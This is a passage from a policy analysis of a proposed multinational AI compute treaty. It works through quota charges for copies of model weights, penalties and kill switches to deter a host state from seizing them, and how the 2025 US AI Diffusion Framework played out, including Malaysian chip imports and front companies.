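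The control test moves the charge to Host after a seizure, but this only partly solves the problem. Host has no quota left that year, so the charge would come out of the next year's quota, leaving it 11 units instead of 35. Host would avoid the charge if it left the treaty first or copied the weights without being detected.

A penalty therefore has to be larger when detection is less likely. If p is the chance that the others detect the theft and P is the number of units they then charge, Host expects to pay

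p × P units.

Under the quota-based formula, Host would be charged 12 units for a lawful copy if the other three states also took copies. If the chance of detecting theft is one half, a 24-unit penalty makes the average charge for a stolen copy the same as for a lawful one. If the chance is one quarter, the penalty has to be 48 units, which is more than Host's annual quota. No penalty in units would deter a state that is ready to leave.

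The threat of losing trade might deter such a state from seizing the model. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, members may buy frontier chips, while countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. He also suggests that the countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips and chip-making machines from the United States to persuade it to join. They could make the same threat to deter a seizure. Withholding supplies would take effect slowly, though, because Host would already have the model and the chips in its data centres.

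The plan's physical safeguard, the shared kill switches, would not be enough if the switches only stopped the chips. Host needs just ten H100s to run B's model, so it could take a copy elsewhere before the others acted. Putting half the computing capacity in other countries would not prevent that.

A switch works much better with the split key. Cutting the power erases a chip's working memory. If the switch also deleted the keys inside the secure enclaves, soldiers who reached the machines afterwards would find only encrypted files that Host could not open alone. The threat to use the switch is also more credible, because the other members could restart the model at a back-up site.

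They would have to act quickly, because Host could send the weights over a ten-gigabit line in about eleven minutes if it got past the chips' protections. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such switches, warns that a developer who finds a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. It says governments currently have no infrastructure for this.

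The host could also cut the cable that carries the signal. A safer design would have the chips stop unless they receive a fresh signed permission from abroad, perhaps every ten minutes. However, an ordinary network fault could then interrupt the service in all four countries.

MacAskill, who presents his plan as work in progress, thinks the United States might well refuse shared switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership at the example's facility were proportional to contributions, B, C and D could destroy half the chips. This would weaken Host's ability to train the next model, but Host would still have thousands more chips than it needed to run the present one.

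None of these switches helps against secret copying, because the other members would not know when to use them. The facility therefore still needs its joint guards.

### The reward for spreading the weights

Suppose B and C take the first two copies and split the 24-unit charge, at 12 units each. If a third state joins, each state's share falls to 8 units, and B and C each get 4 units back.

| Number of holders | Equal share for each holder | Saving for each earlier holder | Total under a full charge for each copy |
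|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | – | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 72 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 96 |

D has only 7 units and cannot pay 8, but B and C would each lend it half a unit, because each would still be 3.5 units better off. Charging in proportion to quotas mainly changes whom B and C want to recruit. D's arrival would save them 2.4 units each, while Host's would save them about 6.7 each, so they would try to recruit Host, the largest state, first.

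The holders receive the whole saving, but all members bear the added risk of theft. If each site had a 5% chance of theft in a given year, going from two sites to three would raise the chance of at least one theft from about 10% to 14%. Holders might accept that increase for 4 units each, even if members without copies would not.

Charging the full amount for each copy removes the reward for recruiting another holder, because C's copy saves B nothing, but B, C and D cannot pay that much. A compromise on equal shares has the same problem. Two holders who cover the whole run pay 12 units each. To remove their reason to recruit a third, the treaty body would have to keep each holder's charge at 12 units or more after the third joined, which D could not pay.

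### Reactions to the Diffusion Framework

The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 is useful evidence because it combined limits based on where chips were going with limits based on where companies were headquartered. It controlled chip exports rather than training, but gave governments and companies similar reasons to move their business.

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies had no limit, and countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country had an allocation equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, which BIS could double if its government gave security assurances.

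Large cloud companies from the first group could get standing permission to build in most middle-group countries. In return, an American company had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The country and company limits were separate. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose chips would count against the host country's allocation until BIS approved the company, and against the company's own allocation after that. Approval could thus shift a company from something like the location rule to something like the operator rule even though its chips stayed in the same place.

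Analysts expected hosts to take advantage of this. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, calculated that one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200 chips could use up a country's entire allocation. CSIS predicted that owners of data centres in the middle group would lease them to approved companies from the first group, because the owners would owe loan payments even if the buildings were empty. A host under the location rule would likewise prefer tenants whose computing counts against someone else's limit.

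The company limits would have affected only a few firms at first. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, defenders of the framework argued that the percentages simply reflected where companies already had their chips. Patel and colleagues found Microsoft close to the 7% limit in Malaysia and Oracle well over it. CSIS, which put Oracle's planned investment there at $6.5 billion, noted that the company could in theory comply by building more in allied countries. A percentage limit therefore rewards expansion, a flaw that fixed training quotas do not have. At 7%, a company would need about 143 units of computing power worldwide to place 10 in Malaysia.

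Buyers could also have used front companies to evade the framework's limits. Each buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count against the country's allocation. To stop companies from splitting their orders, BIS added together all purchases by the same ultimate parent. Patel and colleagues doubted that officials could enforce this, since Huawei had already used a network of shell companies to get round earlier controls. Thirty companies with a hidden common owner could have imported as many chips in one year as a country's allocation allowed in three. The host country would have had little reason to stop them because it would have lost none of its allocation, whereas D loses quota when B uses a front there.

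CSIS also predicted that middle-group countries might pool their computing power and turn to open models, because the controls on weights did not cover published ones. But it said cloud companies might refuse to train a model intended for publication, because the developer could not prove beforehand that it would publish the result. A treaty that let states avoid a charge by promising to publish would face the same problem.

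Almost none of this was tested in practice, because BIS gave up enforcing the framework, whose requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. BIS promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. CSIS had thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the framework, while Rhodium Group had expected revisions.

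The clearest change in behaviour came before the deadline, when Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs, the type of chip AI developers use, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024. These figures come from TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which relied on press reports of official Taiwanese data. CSIS estimated that a country's whole allocation would cost roughly $1.25 billion. Malaysia's imports over those four months were worth about five times that, though some of the chips may have belonged to companies that expected separate allocations.

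Stockpiling is a plausible explanation, and Tom's Hardware linked the accelerating purchases to the approaching deadline. But Malaysia was already building data centres very quickly, buyers faced possible new tariffs, and observers suspected that some chips were going on to China. The import figures do not show how much each cause contributed. BIS had tried to discourage a rush by counting exports from 1 January, but Patel and colleagues noted that nobody knew how companies would report shipments made before the deadline.

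According to TrendForce, later US guidance from BIS was meant to stop the most advanced chips from reaching Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, and unnamed sources estimated that these subsidiaries might already have received hundreds of thousands of them. This suggests that companies will work through foreign subsidiaries if nobody enforces a rule based on where the parent company is headquartered. Much of the trade may have been lawful, so it does not show that companies could have evaded an enforced rule.

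### Remedies and their costs

Open loans of quota would remove most of the reason for front companies. If B could borrow 10 units from D with the treaty body's approval, it would not need a company there, and the other members would know who was using the units. But a poor state might sell its units every year and never develop an AI industry of its own. Companies would still have to disclose their ultimate owners so that inspectors could find undeclared loans.

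The members could prevent a race for the reserve by admitting only jobs too large for the applicant's own quota. B's 24-unit run would qualify, but Host's 20-unit job would not. Host would probably object, because it contributed half the reserve but could rarely use it. Taking turns would be easier for Host to accept, but a small state might wait several years to use the reserve.

Requiring every holder to have enough chips to run the model would do little to stop states from lending their names, because ten H100s cost only about $250,000 at the $25,000 each that CSIS's estimate implies. Letting states carry unused units into the next year would work better, because D would then lose something by using 4.8 units on a copy it did not need. But it would make the cap less predictable. If D carried over 5 units, the parties could train with 105 the following year.

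A treaty would also have to address training done before it took effect. States would have a strong incentive to finish large runs before the first accounting year, just as importers may have hurried to buy chips in 2025. The parties could count training from the day negotiations began, but they would have to rely on estimates for unmetered runs.

A deposit would help protect against seizure by a host that planned to leave the treaty. Host could place money in an account abroad, and an independent court could award the money to the other members if Host took the weights. To deter Host, the deposit would have to be worth about as much to it as the model, which could tie up hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Host would also have to trust the court not to be misled by a false accusation.

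The reward for spreading weights disappears if each state's charge for a copy doesn't depend on how many others take one. The treaty body could set the charges from the start by dividing the 24 units among all four members in proportion to their quotas, whether or not they all wanted copies. The charge for a copy would then be 12 units for Host, 4.8 each for B and C, and 2.4 for D. Any units not charged to a state would stay on the facility account, so the total would still be correct. B would gain nothing from recruiting C, and every state could cover its charge.

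The drawback is that a state would be charged little for a copy. If only B took one, it would control a 24-unit model but be charged only 4.8 units, while the other 19.2 stayed charged to the reserve that all four states had contributed to. Each state would have more reason to ask for its own copy, so the members would need to vote on every export. Members without copies could refuse an export if they thought the risk of theft was too high, but they could also use the vote to keep a rival from getting the model.
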